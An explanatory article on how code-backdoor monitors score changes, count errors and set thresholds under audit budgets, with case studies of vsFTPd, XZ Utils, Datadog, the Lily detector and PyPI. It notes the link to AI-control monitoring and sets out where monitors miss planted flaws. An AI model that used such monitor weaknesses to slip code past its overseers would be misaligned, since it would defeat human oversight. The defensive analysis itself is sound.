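# Suspicion scores, audit budgets and false positives in monitoring code for backdoors

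## What a code-backdoor monitor does and how its errors are counted

A backdoor is code that someone plants in a program to let anyone who knows a secret trigger gain access or make the program misbehave. A code-backdoor monitor is a program or AI model that analyzes code, or its behavior as it runs, and gives each item a suspicion score, which is higher when a backdoor seems more likely. An item can be a whole program, a new release, or a single change that a developer proposes. People have limited time, so they examine only a few of the highest-scoring items by hand.

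### Backdoors and benign bugs

The backdoor in vsFTPd, a server program for transferring files, was very simple. In 2011 attackers broke into the site that distributed the program and replaced version 2.3.4 with an altered copy. If anyone logged in with the characters ":)" in the user name, the altered copy opened a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine. According to Debian's *CVE-2011-2523*, an entry in that Linux distribution's security tracker, people who downloaded the program between 30 June and 3 July got the altered copy. Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd* pointed out at the time that the attackers had not disguised the code.

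The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, was a much harder case. The person who planted it had first spent years earning trust as a maintainer of the project. Andres Freund, a developer who described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, found it in early 2024 because remote logins on his machines were using too much processor time. In his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) timed a failed login at about 0.3 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.8 seconds with it. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the project's public code repository, so a monitor that read only the repository could not have seen that line.

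In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) define a backdoor as an intentional construct that undermines the security a user expects from a system. It has four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In vsFTPd, the input source is the network connection, the trigger is the smiley, the payload is the code that opens the shell, and the privileged state is root access. Later researchers also count planted code that does damage without giving anyone access. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) evaluated a backdoor detector on a test collection that includes a database program that deletes the user's home directory when it encounters a secret keyword.

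The word "intentional" makes the definition awkward to apply. A benign bug is a flaw that a programmer introduces by accident, and it can be just as exploitable as a backdoor. Thomas and Francillon give the example of a login routine that copies the user name and password into a fixed stretch of memory without checking their length. An attacker who sends a long enough input can overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the program. The routine is a backdoor if the programmer left out the check deliberately and an ordinary vulnerability if the programmer forgot it, but the code is the same in both cases.

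Thomas and Francillon sort suspicious constructs into three classes. In an intentional backdoor, the path from trigger to payload is explicit in the code, as with a secret password that skips the normal login. A deniable backdoor looks like a bug, but circumstances outside the code suggest that someone meant it. An accidental vulnerability also looks like a bug, but nothing suggests intent. Thomas and Francillon conclude that nobody can tell a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds alone. An investigator can look at who made the change, when, and whether there was a legitimate reason for it, but this relies on human intuition and does not prove intent.

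It is difficult to know how often the hard case, a planted flaw that passes for a mistake, comes up. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real-world backdoors and found that all had explicit triggers and payloads, so none was deniable. But someone had already recognised these as backdoors. A flaw that passed for a mistake would most likely have been recorded as an ordinary vulnerability and left out of a sample like this.

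### From a code change to a decision

The monitor gives a suspicion score to each item that arrives, such as a pull request, which is a developer's request to merge changes into a project's main code. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the monitor flags the item. Otherwise, the item goes through. A person then audits the flagged item, which means examining it and blocking the change if they decide it is a backdoor, or accepting it if they decide it is not. An organisation's audit budget is the number of audits, or hours of auditing, that it can carry out in a given period.

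Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, runs a process of this kind on its own code, described in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues. The company handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. A language model reads the changed lines with some context, such as the author and the type of repository, and returns a verdict of benign or malicious with written reasons. A malicious verdict alerts the security engineers, who investigate. During a trial of several months, the security teams marked every alert as a true or false positive and used the results to adjust the model's instructions.

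This arrangement differs from the outline above in two ways. The model returns a verdict where other monitors return a number, which amounts to a score with only two values and a threshold between them. The engineers also say the pipeline takes in pull requests that developers have already merged, so a confirmed alarm means reverting a change rather than blocking it.

Kokkonis and colleagues designed their detector, Lily, to act earlier. It runs each new version of a program on many automatically generated inputs and looks for behaviour that is both new and unusual for that program. A project can make Lily one of the automatic checks that every change must pass, so that a flag blocks the change until somebody deals with it. This protects users sooner, but every false alarm delays an honest developer.

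In the vsFTPd example, the altered release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines across five files. Lily narrowed these to seven lines in one file, and a reviewer who reads them can see that they open a remote shell. After Lily selected the lines, the reviewer still had to decide what the code was for and whether to reject the release.

AI-safety researchers have adopted the same terms, "suspicion score" and "audit budget", for setups where one AI model checks code written by another, as *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) describes.

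### Counting the outcomes

A program either contains a backdoor or does not, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 programs contain a backdoor and the other 990 are "honest", meaning only that nobody planted a backdoor in them.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives, or misses) | 10 |
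| Honest | 32 (false positives, or false alarms) | 958 (true negatives) | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that contain a backdoor, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of backdoored items that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest items that the monitor flags, here 32 of 990, or about 3.2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are backdoored, here 8 of 40, or 20%.

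The false-positive rate and precision both concern false alarms, but the first is calculated over all honest programs and the second over all flagged programs. In the table, the monitor wrongly flags only about one honest program in thirty, yet four out of five programs that reach an auditor are honest. Precision also depends on the base rate, while the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not, as long as the kinds of backdoored and honest programs stay the same.

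Plain accuracy, the share of all items the monitor gets right, is close to useless here. The monitor in the table is right about 966 programs, or 96.6%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 990 and catch no backdoors. Datadog's engineers therefore also track balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest items that pass. On the invented set, the monitor in the table scores about 88% on this measure, and the monitor that never flags anything scores 50%.

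All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. If the defenders lower it so that the monitor flags 9 of the 10 backdoored programs and 99 of the 990 honest ones, the detection rate rises to 90% and the false-positive rate to 10%. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The example monitor's curve passes through (3.2%, 80%) and (10%, 90%).

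The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored program scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. With 10 backdoored and 990 honest programs, the set of 1,000 contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one backdoored and one honest program. If the backdoored program scores higher in 9,405 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Scores that carried no information would give 0.5.

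Filling in such a table requires knowing which items are backdoored, and in daily use nobody knows this. After auditing its 40 flagged programs, an organisation has a fair idea of how many were backdoored, but it doesn't know about the two misses among the 960 that passed. Testers therefore measure detection rates on items whose status they already know. One way to do this is to insert seeded backdoors, which are harmless backdoors that the defenders write themselves, and count how many the monitor flags. Measuring the false-positive rate requires only honest items. Defenders can score a collection of these in advance, called a calibration set, and use the scores to choose the threshold.

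Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily this way. They planted one backdoor in each of 13 open-source programs and ran the detector 20 times on each altered version, because the method relies partly on chance. Lily caught the backdoor in 233 of the 260 runs, a detection rate of 90%. On 432 honest changes, which they had checked by hand, it raised a false alarm in 17 of 8,640 runs, or 0.2%. The detection rate is a share of runs, and Lily caught each of the 13 backdoors at least once. Precision in everyday use can't be calculated from these figures, because the experimenters chose the mix of honest and backdoored changes.

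When a monitor reviews many pull requests, small differences in the false-positive rate greatly change the number of false alarms. Datadog's first prototype had a rate above 10%, which would mean more than 1,000 false alarms on 10,000 pull requests a week. Lamb and colleagues report that they brought the rate below 0.03% over six months, which would mean fewer than three. The lower rate is the company's own figure, and the post lists it among results on a test set of "hundreds" of pull requests. A single false alarm in a set of that size would put the rate above 0.1%, so the figure presumably comes from the much larger stream of daily changes.

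The table also covers only the monitor's errors. An auditor can mistake a real backdoor for a bug. If that happened with two of the eight flagged backdoors in the invented set, the monitor's detection rate would still be 80%, but the whole process would have stopped only six of the ten.

### Why people still make the decision

In September 2024, S3C2, a research centre for software supply-chain security, brought together 12 practitioners from nine companies to discuss the security of the code their products depend on. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of them could name a good way to detect malicious commits (recorded changes to a code base). They knew of rules of thumb, such as banning ready-compiled files from a repository or requiring several people to approve each change, but requiring several approvals does not work for most open-source packages,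 which have one or two active maintainers. The practitioners therefore relied on human review, though they recognised that reviewers make mistakes and that a commit that looks harmless by itself can be malicious in combination with others.

One participant compared the task to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop running, which provably no program can solve in every case. The comparison correctly suggests that no detector can be right about every possible program, but a monitor that is right often enough to guide a reviewer would still be useful. Intent is a separate difficulty, because even complete knowledge of what a piece of code does would not show whether its author meant it to do that.

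A discussion among a dozen people is weak evidence about what is technically possible, and the tests of Lily and Datadog's system both came out later. But three further S3C2 meetings in 2025, each with a new panel, reached much the same view of intent. In March, 18 practitioners from 17 organisations agreed that one can infer intent only from what a commit leads to (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025, *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*). One of them added that a single commit shows little, and that a contributor's whole history shows more. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) saw no significant progress on attributing intent in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, their summary of a July meeting with six US government agencies. In September, detection still depended on human judgment and imperfect rules of thumb, according to Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*.

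Relying on human review also assumes that somebody reviews the code. At the July meeting, one participant said that in practice no one really reads open-source code, although in principle anyone can.

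## How a monitor turns code into a suspicion score

Hardly anyone reads open-source code unprompted, so the suspicion score largely determines which items a person ever looks at. A monitor can compute the score by adding up points for suspicious patterns, running a trained classifier, asking a language model, or executing the program and watching for abnormal behaviour. Most of the evidence on the first three methods comes from searches for malicious packages on PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript code. Malicious packages include more than backdoors. Many steal passwords or files as soon as someone installs them, with no secret trigger, so detection rates for them probably overstate how well the same methods would catch a well-hidden backdoor.

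### Weighted rules

The simplest monitor is a list of patterns, each worth a set number of points. An expert might assign one point to a network connection, three to code that runs during installation, and four to a command that decodes hidden text and executes it. The monitor searches the source code and adds up the points for every pattern it finds, so a package that does all three things scores eight. It also lists the matches so that an auditor knows where to look.

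GuardDog and Bandit, two scanners for Python code, search for patterns of this kind. Such rules usually fail because honest programs contain the same patterns. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) compared GuardDog with trained classifiers on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 honest Python packages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, GuardDog caught 6.63% of the malicious packages and the best classifier caught 95.27%. A looser setting would presumably raise GuardDog's detection rate, but it would also flag more honest packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) puts the reported false-positive rates of existing PyPI detectors at 15 to 30%.

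Rules that match patterns also struggle with new threats and variations on old ones, although they do well on known threats (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MALTOTAL*).

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns its weights from labelled examples, so no expert has to choose them. Montaruli and colleagues first turned each package into a list of numbers, including how often the code uses each of 215 security-sensitive functions, how often it contains suspicious sequences, such as collecting information about the computer and then opening a network connection, and how random the text in the program looks. XGBoost, a standard learning method, then built a series of small decision trees from these numbers, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. For a new package, the trees' combined output is a number between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability that the package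 is malicious.

How well such a classifier works depends on how closely the code it scores resembles its training examples. When Montaruli and colleagues ran theirs on 122,398 releases uploaded to PyPI over 80 days, it caught 242 of the 354 malicious ones, or 68%, at the same 1% false-positive rate. After they added those releases to the training data, the retrained classifier caught 77% of the malicious releases in a later stream of uploads, compared with 68% for the original.

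Counting function calls also reveals little about their purpose. *MalGuard* (2025), another trained classifier, flagged 144 of 64,348 PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos that made suspicious calls but did no harm.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read the code and a written instruction, then return a score on a scale such as 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, or a verdict with reasons. Zhao and colleagues instruct their model to find sensitive operations in the code, trace the data that reaches them, and assess the intent. The model then returns a true-or-false verdict, a category such as backdoor or ransomware, and a short explanation, which gives the auditor a place to start. Auditors cannot rank flagged items using only a yes-or-no verdict, such as the one from Datadog's pull-request monitor.

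The wording of the instruction determines what the score measures. A monitor asked whether code is exploitable should give a high score to the login routine that copies a password into memory without checking its length, whether the programmer forgot the check or left it out on purpose. It will therefore push benign bugs to the top of the queue. A monitor asked whether someone planted the flaw has to guess at intent, and the code alone may contain no evidence of it. This wording suits backdoors with an explicit trigger and payload, but a monitor using it will probably give low scores to planted flaws that look like mistakes.

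Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's verdict on the same code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models identical code and varied the text around it, for example by asking them to verify that the code met security standards or to identify security threats. All eight models changed some of their verdicts, and how the task was worded had more effect than the stated author or the result of an earlier scan. More alarming wording generally raised the detection rate and the false-positive rate by nearly the same amount and barely changed precision. Rewording the instruction therefore worked much like moving the threshold, and a threshold that suits one wording may be badly wrong for another. Comments in the code and statements about its purpose can also change scores.

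In practice, language models tend to flag too much code. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with five styles of instruction. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. Average F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.40 for the worst model to 0.99 for the best. Each setting used only 10 malicious and 93 safe files, so small differences between models mean little. Most of the models were small, and the one proprietary model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so stronger models may do better.

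Ryan and colleagues also had the models name the signs of malice in each malicious package. The models found signs that have a recognisable code pattern but missed those that depend on the wider context or the author's intent. A familiar pattern can also cause a false positive. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest npm package that a model flagged only because it contained a harmless block of encoded code.

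### Ties and unstable scores

When a model scores thousands of changes in whole numbers, many get the same score. Suppose a team can audit 20 changes a week, and twelve changes score 9 or 10 while another 40 score 8. The team audits the twelve and has eight audits left for the 40 tied changes. If it chooses among them at random, a backdoor with a score of 8 has a one in five chance of being audited. Random choice makes that chance known and equal for all the tied changes, whereas taking them in order of arrival would favour some for no good reason. AUROC also treats tied items equally, counting a tie between a backdoored item and an honest one as half a win.

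A finer scale does not reliably reduce tied scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had language models score pairs of chatbot answers and compared the scores with people's preferences. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, ties fell from 35% to 24%.

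Most of the lost information is still inside the model. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including each number on the scale. Normally the monitor keeps only the most likely number. It can instead multiply each number by its probability and add up the results:

score = Σ k × p(k)

where p(k) is the probability that the model gives to the number k. Suppose the model gives one change a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both get a 7 if the monitor keeps the most likely number. Their weighted scores are 7.4 and 6.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a general argument of this kind for why the most likely score discards information that the weighted score keeps.

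Researchers had used weighted scores since at least 2023, but Wang and colleagues tested them much more widely. The weighted score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two answers tied on the 9-point scale, the weighted score matched people's preference 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A team that breaks ties at random therefore loses useful information if it could get the model's probabilities, which some providers do not reveal.

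Wang and colleagues also found that models often did better without a written explanation before the score. Reasoning first made the models concentrate their probability on one number, so the weighted score carried less information. Applying this finding to backdoors would be rash. Judging a chatbot's answer rarely requires following data through several functions, as finding a backdoor can, and a model that skips the reasoning may miss what the code does.

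Scores also change from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model tested on one set of chatbot conversations gave the same judgment three times in a row only 61.3% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports three scores for each of 312 computer-read tables. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the tables, and the typical gap was small, but the largest was 25 points. A gap that large could easily move a code change from the middle of a queue to the top.

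Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If r is the reliability of one score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between items, then the average of k runs has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), a language model scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability of one score was 0.748, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.937 for the average of five, which matches the study's figure. Averaging also breaks some ties, because the mean of several whole-number scores can be a fraction. Averaging five scores takes five times as many model calls as using one.

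If a model misreads a piece of code the same way every time, its scores will be consistent but wrong, and averaging them won't correct the error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures agreement between runs separately from agreement with human judges. It averages three scores from 0 to 100, with a written description for each band of 20 points.

### Running the code: the Lily study

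Rules, classifiers and language models usually work from the text of a program. Lily, the detector that Kokkonis and colleagues built, uses what the program does when it runs. The program's inputs come from fuzzing, a testing method that randomly alters existing inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. For each input kept, Lily records a profile of the run, which is the set of system call types the program used. A system call is a request to the operating system, for instance to open a file, start another program or accept a network connection.

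To vet a new version, Lily first runs it on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions. The resulting profiles define normal behaviour. Lily then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and compares each new input's profile with the normal ones. If the profile exactly matches one of them, Lily treats the input as safe. Otherwise, it runs the same input on the old version. If the old version produces the same profile, the change cannot be responsible, and Lily again treats the input as safe. If the two profiles differ, Lily raises a flag.

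Lily defines normal behaviour by running the new version of the program on saved inputs. If a developer adds a log file that the program writes to on every run, those writes therefore become part of the normal profiles and cause no alarm. A backdoor responds only to its secret trigger, which the saved inputs are unlikely to contain, so its behaviour probably stays out of the profiles.

Besides the 432 safe and 13 backdoored commits, Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on whole releases of the same 13 programs. They took 50 pairs of older and newer versions shipped with the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu, and added a backdoor to a copy of the newer version in each pair. Three of the 13 backdoors reproduced real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the other ten were synthetic. They ran 20 ten-minute trials on each release, as they had on each commit.

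| | Backdoored: trials with a flag | Safe: trials with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Three programs account for most of the missed releases. Lily caught the backdoors in releases of ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile in only 97 of 240 trials, compared with 731 of 760 (96%) for the other ten programs. The researchers attribute the difference to immature fuzzing harnesses. A harness is the small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the program, and in older releases it often exercised less of the program's code. Any monitor that works by running programs has this weakness, because it cannot flag behaviour that its tests don't trigger.

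The false alarms were also concentrated in a few commits and releases. Twelve of the 17 on commits came from four large merges in PHP, and 40 of the 43 on releases came from two releases of libsndfile. Those two releases raised an alarm in all 20 trials, so repeating the test would not have cleared them. If a team ranked releases by the share of trials that raised an alarm, these two harmless releases would have tied for first with the most obvious backdoors.

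Requiring behaviour to be both unusual and new kept false alarms much lower. They rose to 14% of trials on commits and 20% on releases when the researchers flagged everything unusual, and to 10% and 58% when they flagged everything new. Releases bundle months or years of changes, so new behaviour is common in them and is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own.

Lily picks out changed lines for a reviewer to read if they ran on the suspicious input and led to the unusual system calls. Its reports on backdoored releases averaged between 1 and 12 lines per program, though the releases differed from their predecessors by about 1,600 to more than two million lines. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that each pointed to code that revealed the backdoor.

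These are strong results for a fully automatic ten-minute test, but the backdoors are of a kind that favours it. All 13 have an explicit payload, such as running a command, or a built-in password, so the results are little evidence of how well the test would detect planted flaws that pass for mistakes. The test collection also comes from the same research group, and nobody has yet reported a long trial on live projects.

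### A correct order and a true probability

Scores can rank items correctly without being true probabilities. They are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that, for example, one in five of the items that score 0.2 contains a backdoor. A team with a fixed budget of 20 audits does not need calibrated scores, because it audits the 20 highest-scoring items, and those would be the same if the monitor halved every score.

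Suppose an audit costs $300 and a missed backdoor costs $600,000. If an audit always recognises a backdoor, it is worth the money whenever the probability of one exceeds 300/600,000, or 1 in 2,000. A team that weighs costs in this way needs to know whether an item's probability really is above 1 in 2,000, and it can't tell that from the item's place in the queue.

A classifier's score can be very far from the true probability that a package is malicious. Montaruli and colleagues' original training collection contained nearly as many malicious packages as honest ones, but the live stream contained about 345 honest releases for each malicious one. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on an evenly balanced collection, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a package is malicious are 9 to 1 in that collection. In the live stream, the odds are 9 to 345, a probability of about 2.5%. Correcting for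 the live ratio lowers every score but doesn't change their order, so a team that audits the top 20 would pick the same packages either way and wouldn't notice the problem.

Language models' confidence can't be assumed to be calibrated either. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that earlier research often found that the models' confidence didn't match how often they were right, and that later corrections only partly fixed this. The usual correction is to score items whose status is known, then fit a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. *ObliVul* (2026), which scores individual functions for vulnerabilities, applies this kind of correction and treats deciding which predictions to review first as a separate question.

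The correction is hard to make for backdoors because there are so few real cases to fit the curve to. A team would have to audit many thousands of items to check whether a given score means a 1 in 2,000 chance of a backdoor. The team can use seeded backdoors to measure how often backdoored code gets a high score, but not how common real backdoors are, since the defenders decide how many to plant. Ranking is therefore the more realistic aim for most teams, and a calculation based on costs should use a wide range of probabilities.

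### What happens when a monitor splits a large change

Every language model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a file exceeds the limit, a monitor may split it, cut it short or skip it. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran two kinds of language-model detector on 512 large npm files. The detectors analyzed only 69.1 to 85.7% of the files, depending on the detector and the model. After a program stripped out irrelevant code and shortened long strings, the share rose to at least 98.8%. A skipped file has no score, and a team that treats a missing score as a low one will let the file through unread.

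Smaller pieces can also make detection easier. In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues gave a language model 250 malicious projects in five programming languages. When given whole projects, the model could not process 25.2% of them because they were too long, and it missed 4.1% overall. When given only a short extract containing the malicious logic from each project, it could process all of them and missed 0.5%. But the researchers chose the extracts by hand, which isn't possible when the location of the malicious code is unknown. They also left out projects without malicious code, so the pilot could not measure how shorter extracts affect false alarms.

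Splitting tends to increase false alarms, because each part is another chance for one. Suppose a monitor divides an honest change into seven parts, wrongly flags each part with a probability of 1%, and flags the whole change if it flags any part. If the errors are independent, the probability that all seven parts pass is 0.99⁷, or about 93.2%. The false-positive rate for the whole change is therefore

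1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

If a monitor checks each of the n parts of a harmless code change separately, with a false-positive rate of a per part, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. At a 1% rate per part, a change in 70 parts would have about a 50% chance of a false alarm.

Errors on parts of the same change are unlikely to be independent. If a developer's unusual style causes the monitor to wrongly flag one part, it will probably do the same for the others. In the extreme case, where the monitor always flags all seven parts or none, the false positive rate for the whole change stays at 1%. The rate can be at most 7%, which it reaches if no change has more than one wrongly flagged part.

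To bring the false positive rate for a seven-part change down to 1%, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.14% per part, again assuming independence. That requires a higher threshold, which will miss more backdoors. If changes are ranked by the score of their most suspicious part, large changes will also tend to rank higher simply because they have more parts.

Splitting also complicates the detection rate. Suppose the backdoor is in one of the seven parts, and the monitor flags that part 60% of the time. The monitor can also wrongly flag any of the other six, so under the same assumptions it flags the whole change 62.3% of the time. In the extra 2.3% of cases, the auditor receives the right change but is pointed to the wrong code. Worse, if the trigger is in one part and the payload in another, both parts may look harmless on their own.

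A team can avoid some of these errors by choosing its threshold on whole changes. It would split each change in the calibration set and combine the scores of the parts as the monitor does in daily use, then count how many honest changes are flagged. This measures the false-positive rate directly, without assuming that the scores are independent, but a single threshold would still flag large changes more often than small ones.

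## How a fixed audit budget sets the threshold

A team can use a calibration set to find the false-positive rate at each threshold, but it must choose the target rate some other way. It can weigh the cost of audits against the harm from missed backdoors, but it still needs enough auditors to handle the flags. For most teams, the number of audits they have time for determines the target rate.

### The budget equation

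Suppose N items arrive in a week, a share b of them contain a backdoor, and the team can carry out B audits. The monitor flags N × b × detection rate of the backdoored items and N × (1 − b) × false-positive rate of the honest ones. The right threshold is the one at which the two add up to the budget:

N × [b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate] = B

Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so apart from ties only one setting fits. When backdoors are rare, the first term is close to zero and 1 − b is close to 1, which leaves

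false-positive rate ≈ B / N

This last formula doesn't depend on the monitor. A better monitor catches more backdoors at the same false-positive rate, but it doesn't change the rate the audit budget allows.

In an invented organisation, developers make 10,000 code changes a week, two of them backdoored. Auditors have 10 hours a week and need 12 minutes per audit, so they can do 50 audits and the monitor can flag 0.5% of the changes. The table shows how the monitor would perform at five settings, with detection rates calculated from a simple formula for the ROC curve.

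| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Honest changes flagged a week | Backdoored changes flagged a week (average) | Audit time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 1,000 | 1.88 | 200 hours |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 1.20 | 20 hours |
| 0.5% | 43% | 50 | 0.86 | 10 hours |
| 0.25% | 27% | 25 | 0.54 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 13% | 10 | 0.26 | 2 hours |

The team has enough audit time for the 0.5% row, give or take one audit. The exact solution of the budget equation is 0.49%, because the flagged backdoors need audits too. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 hours a week would raise the detection rate from 43% to 60%. Reaching 94% would take 200 hours a week, or five people working full time.

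If the volume doubles to 20,000 changes a week and the budget stays at 50 audits, the share of changes the team can audit halves to 0.25%. The detection rate falls from 43% to 27%, although the monitor is as good as before. If the number of backdoors also doubles, the team will catch slightly more, 1.08 a week on average compared with 0.86, but it will miss 2.92 a week compared with 1.14. If none of the extra changes contains a backdoor, it will catch only 0.54 a week.

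### Twenty minutes a week at PyPI

PyPI once had a much smaller budget than this. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from the group that maintains PyPI and one academic security researcher. Three interviews is a small sample, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI for malware at the time. The interviewees said an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week responding to malware reports, and an alert took about one minute to check. Each week, about 20,000 new releases arrived and administrators took down about 20 malicious packages.

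With 20 audits for 20,000 releases, B/N is 0.1%. But about 0.1% of the releases were malicious, so the approximation fails and the full equation is needed. A perfect monitor would flag 20 malicious packages a week, and checking them would use all 20 audits, so the allowable false-positive rate would be zero. A monitor that caught half of the malicious packages would leave ten audits for false alarms, which allows a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

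This explains why the administrators interviewed wanted a false-positive rate of effectively zero. They considered even 0.01% too high, although that is only two false alarms a week. Vu and colleagues put the requirement at 0.001% or less for a scanner that checks releases after publication, or about one false alarm every five weeks. In return, the administrators would accept many misses. They mainly wanted to clear out frequent, low-effort attacks, and they pointed out that many malicious packages have almost no downloads.

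The tools of the time fell far short of this. Vu and colleagues ran three rule-based scanners on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular packages and 986 packages chosen at random. When any alert counted as a flag, the false-positive rates ranged from 15% to 97%. At 15%, 20,000 releases would produce 3,000 false alarms a week, or 50 hours of work at a minute each. Requiring more alerts before flagging a package didn't solve the problem, because the scanners reported far fewer malicious packages when the threshold was above four alerts. At those thresholds, PyPI's own checks found none when they covered only the installation script. PyPI introduced those checks as a pilot in 2020, and its administrators switched them off two years later.

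PyPI now relies on outsiders for most of the scanning and the first round of auditing. Security companies and independent researchers run their own tools, sort through the false alarms and report what is left. They do this partly for publicity, and they can tolerate higher false-positive rates than the administrators can. Any logged-in user can also press a "Report project as malware" button, which PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced alongside a reporting interface for programs.

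These reports take little time to check. According to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024), administrators resolved over 90% of issues within a day and spent less than a minute on over 95% of those. In its review of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports, about 40 a week. Administrators dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The number is rising, and *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) reported more than 2,800 since the previous year's conference. PyPI still had only one full-time safety employee in May 2026 (Hopper, 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*).

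Since August 2024, administrators have also been able to quarantine a project, which stops people from easily installing it and can be reversed. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months and later cleared only one. Precision was this high because the reporters had already discarded most false alarms. The hours they spent doing so are part of the real audit budget but don't appear in PyPI's figures.

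PyPI now quarantines some packages without waiting for an administrator. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers published password-stealing versions of two established packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. Reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight, and in the telnyx case they triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. This rule also sets a threshold, but on the weight of the reports instead of a suspicion score. An early proposal in 2024 was to require reports from two trusted reporters, or from one trusted reporter and one ordinary user.

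The automatic quarantine of telnyx came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. The automatic system may have had to wait for enough reports. Two cases are too few to tell which method is faster, but both show how little time there is to respond. People downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine.

### Batches, fixed thresholds and moving thresholds

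If a team can audit 50 changes a week, the simplest way to keep to that budget is to collect the week's changes, sort them by score and audit the top 50. Nobody has to choose a threshold in advance, because the 50th-highest score serves as one. The team stays within budget even if the monitor's scores all drift upwards.

The drawback is that a backdoor arriving on Monday may wait a week for an audit. That is acceptable if the change stays blocked until then, but too slow for a package like LiteLLM that thousands of people install every hour. Daily batches shorten the wait but use the budget less well. A team that does ten audits each weekday will skip the eleventh most suspicious change on a Tuesday with many suspicious changes, then audit less suspicious ones on Wednesday.

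With a threshold fixed in advance, the monitor can flag each change as soon as it arrives, but the number of flags varies by chance. If every change independently has a 0.5% chance of being flagged, the weekly total averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, and it exceeds 50 in nearly half of weeks. To go over budget only about one week in twenty, the team would have to aim for an average of 40 flags a week, a rate of 0.4%, and accept a lower detection rate.

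The number of flags will probably vary more than this because suspicious items arrive in clusters. In 2024, two malware campaigns each brought PyPI about 500 reports, compared with roughly 2,000 messages from all sources in a year. A team with a fixed threshold therefore needs a rule for busy weeks, such as auditing the highest-scoring items first and keeping the rest blocked.

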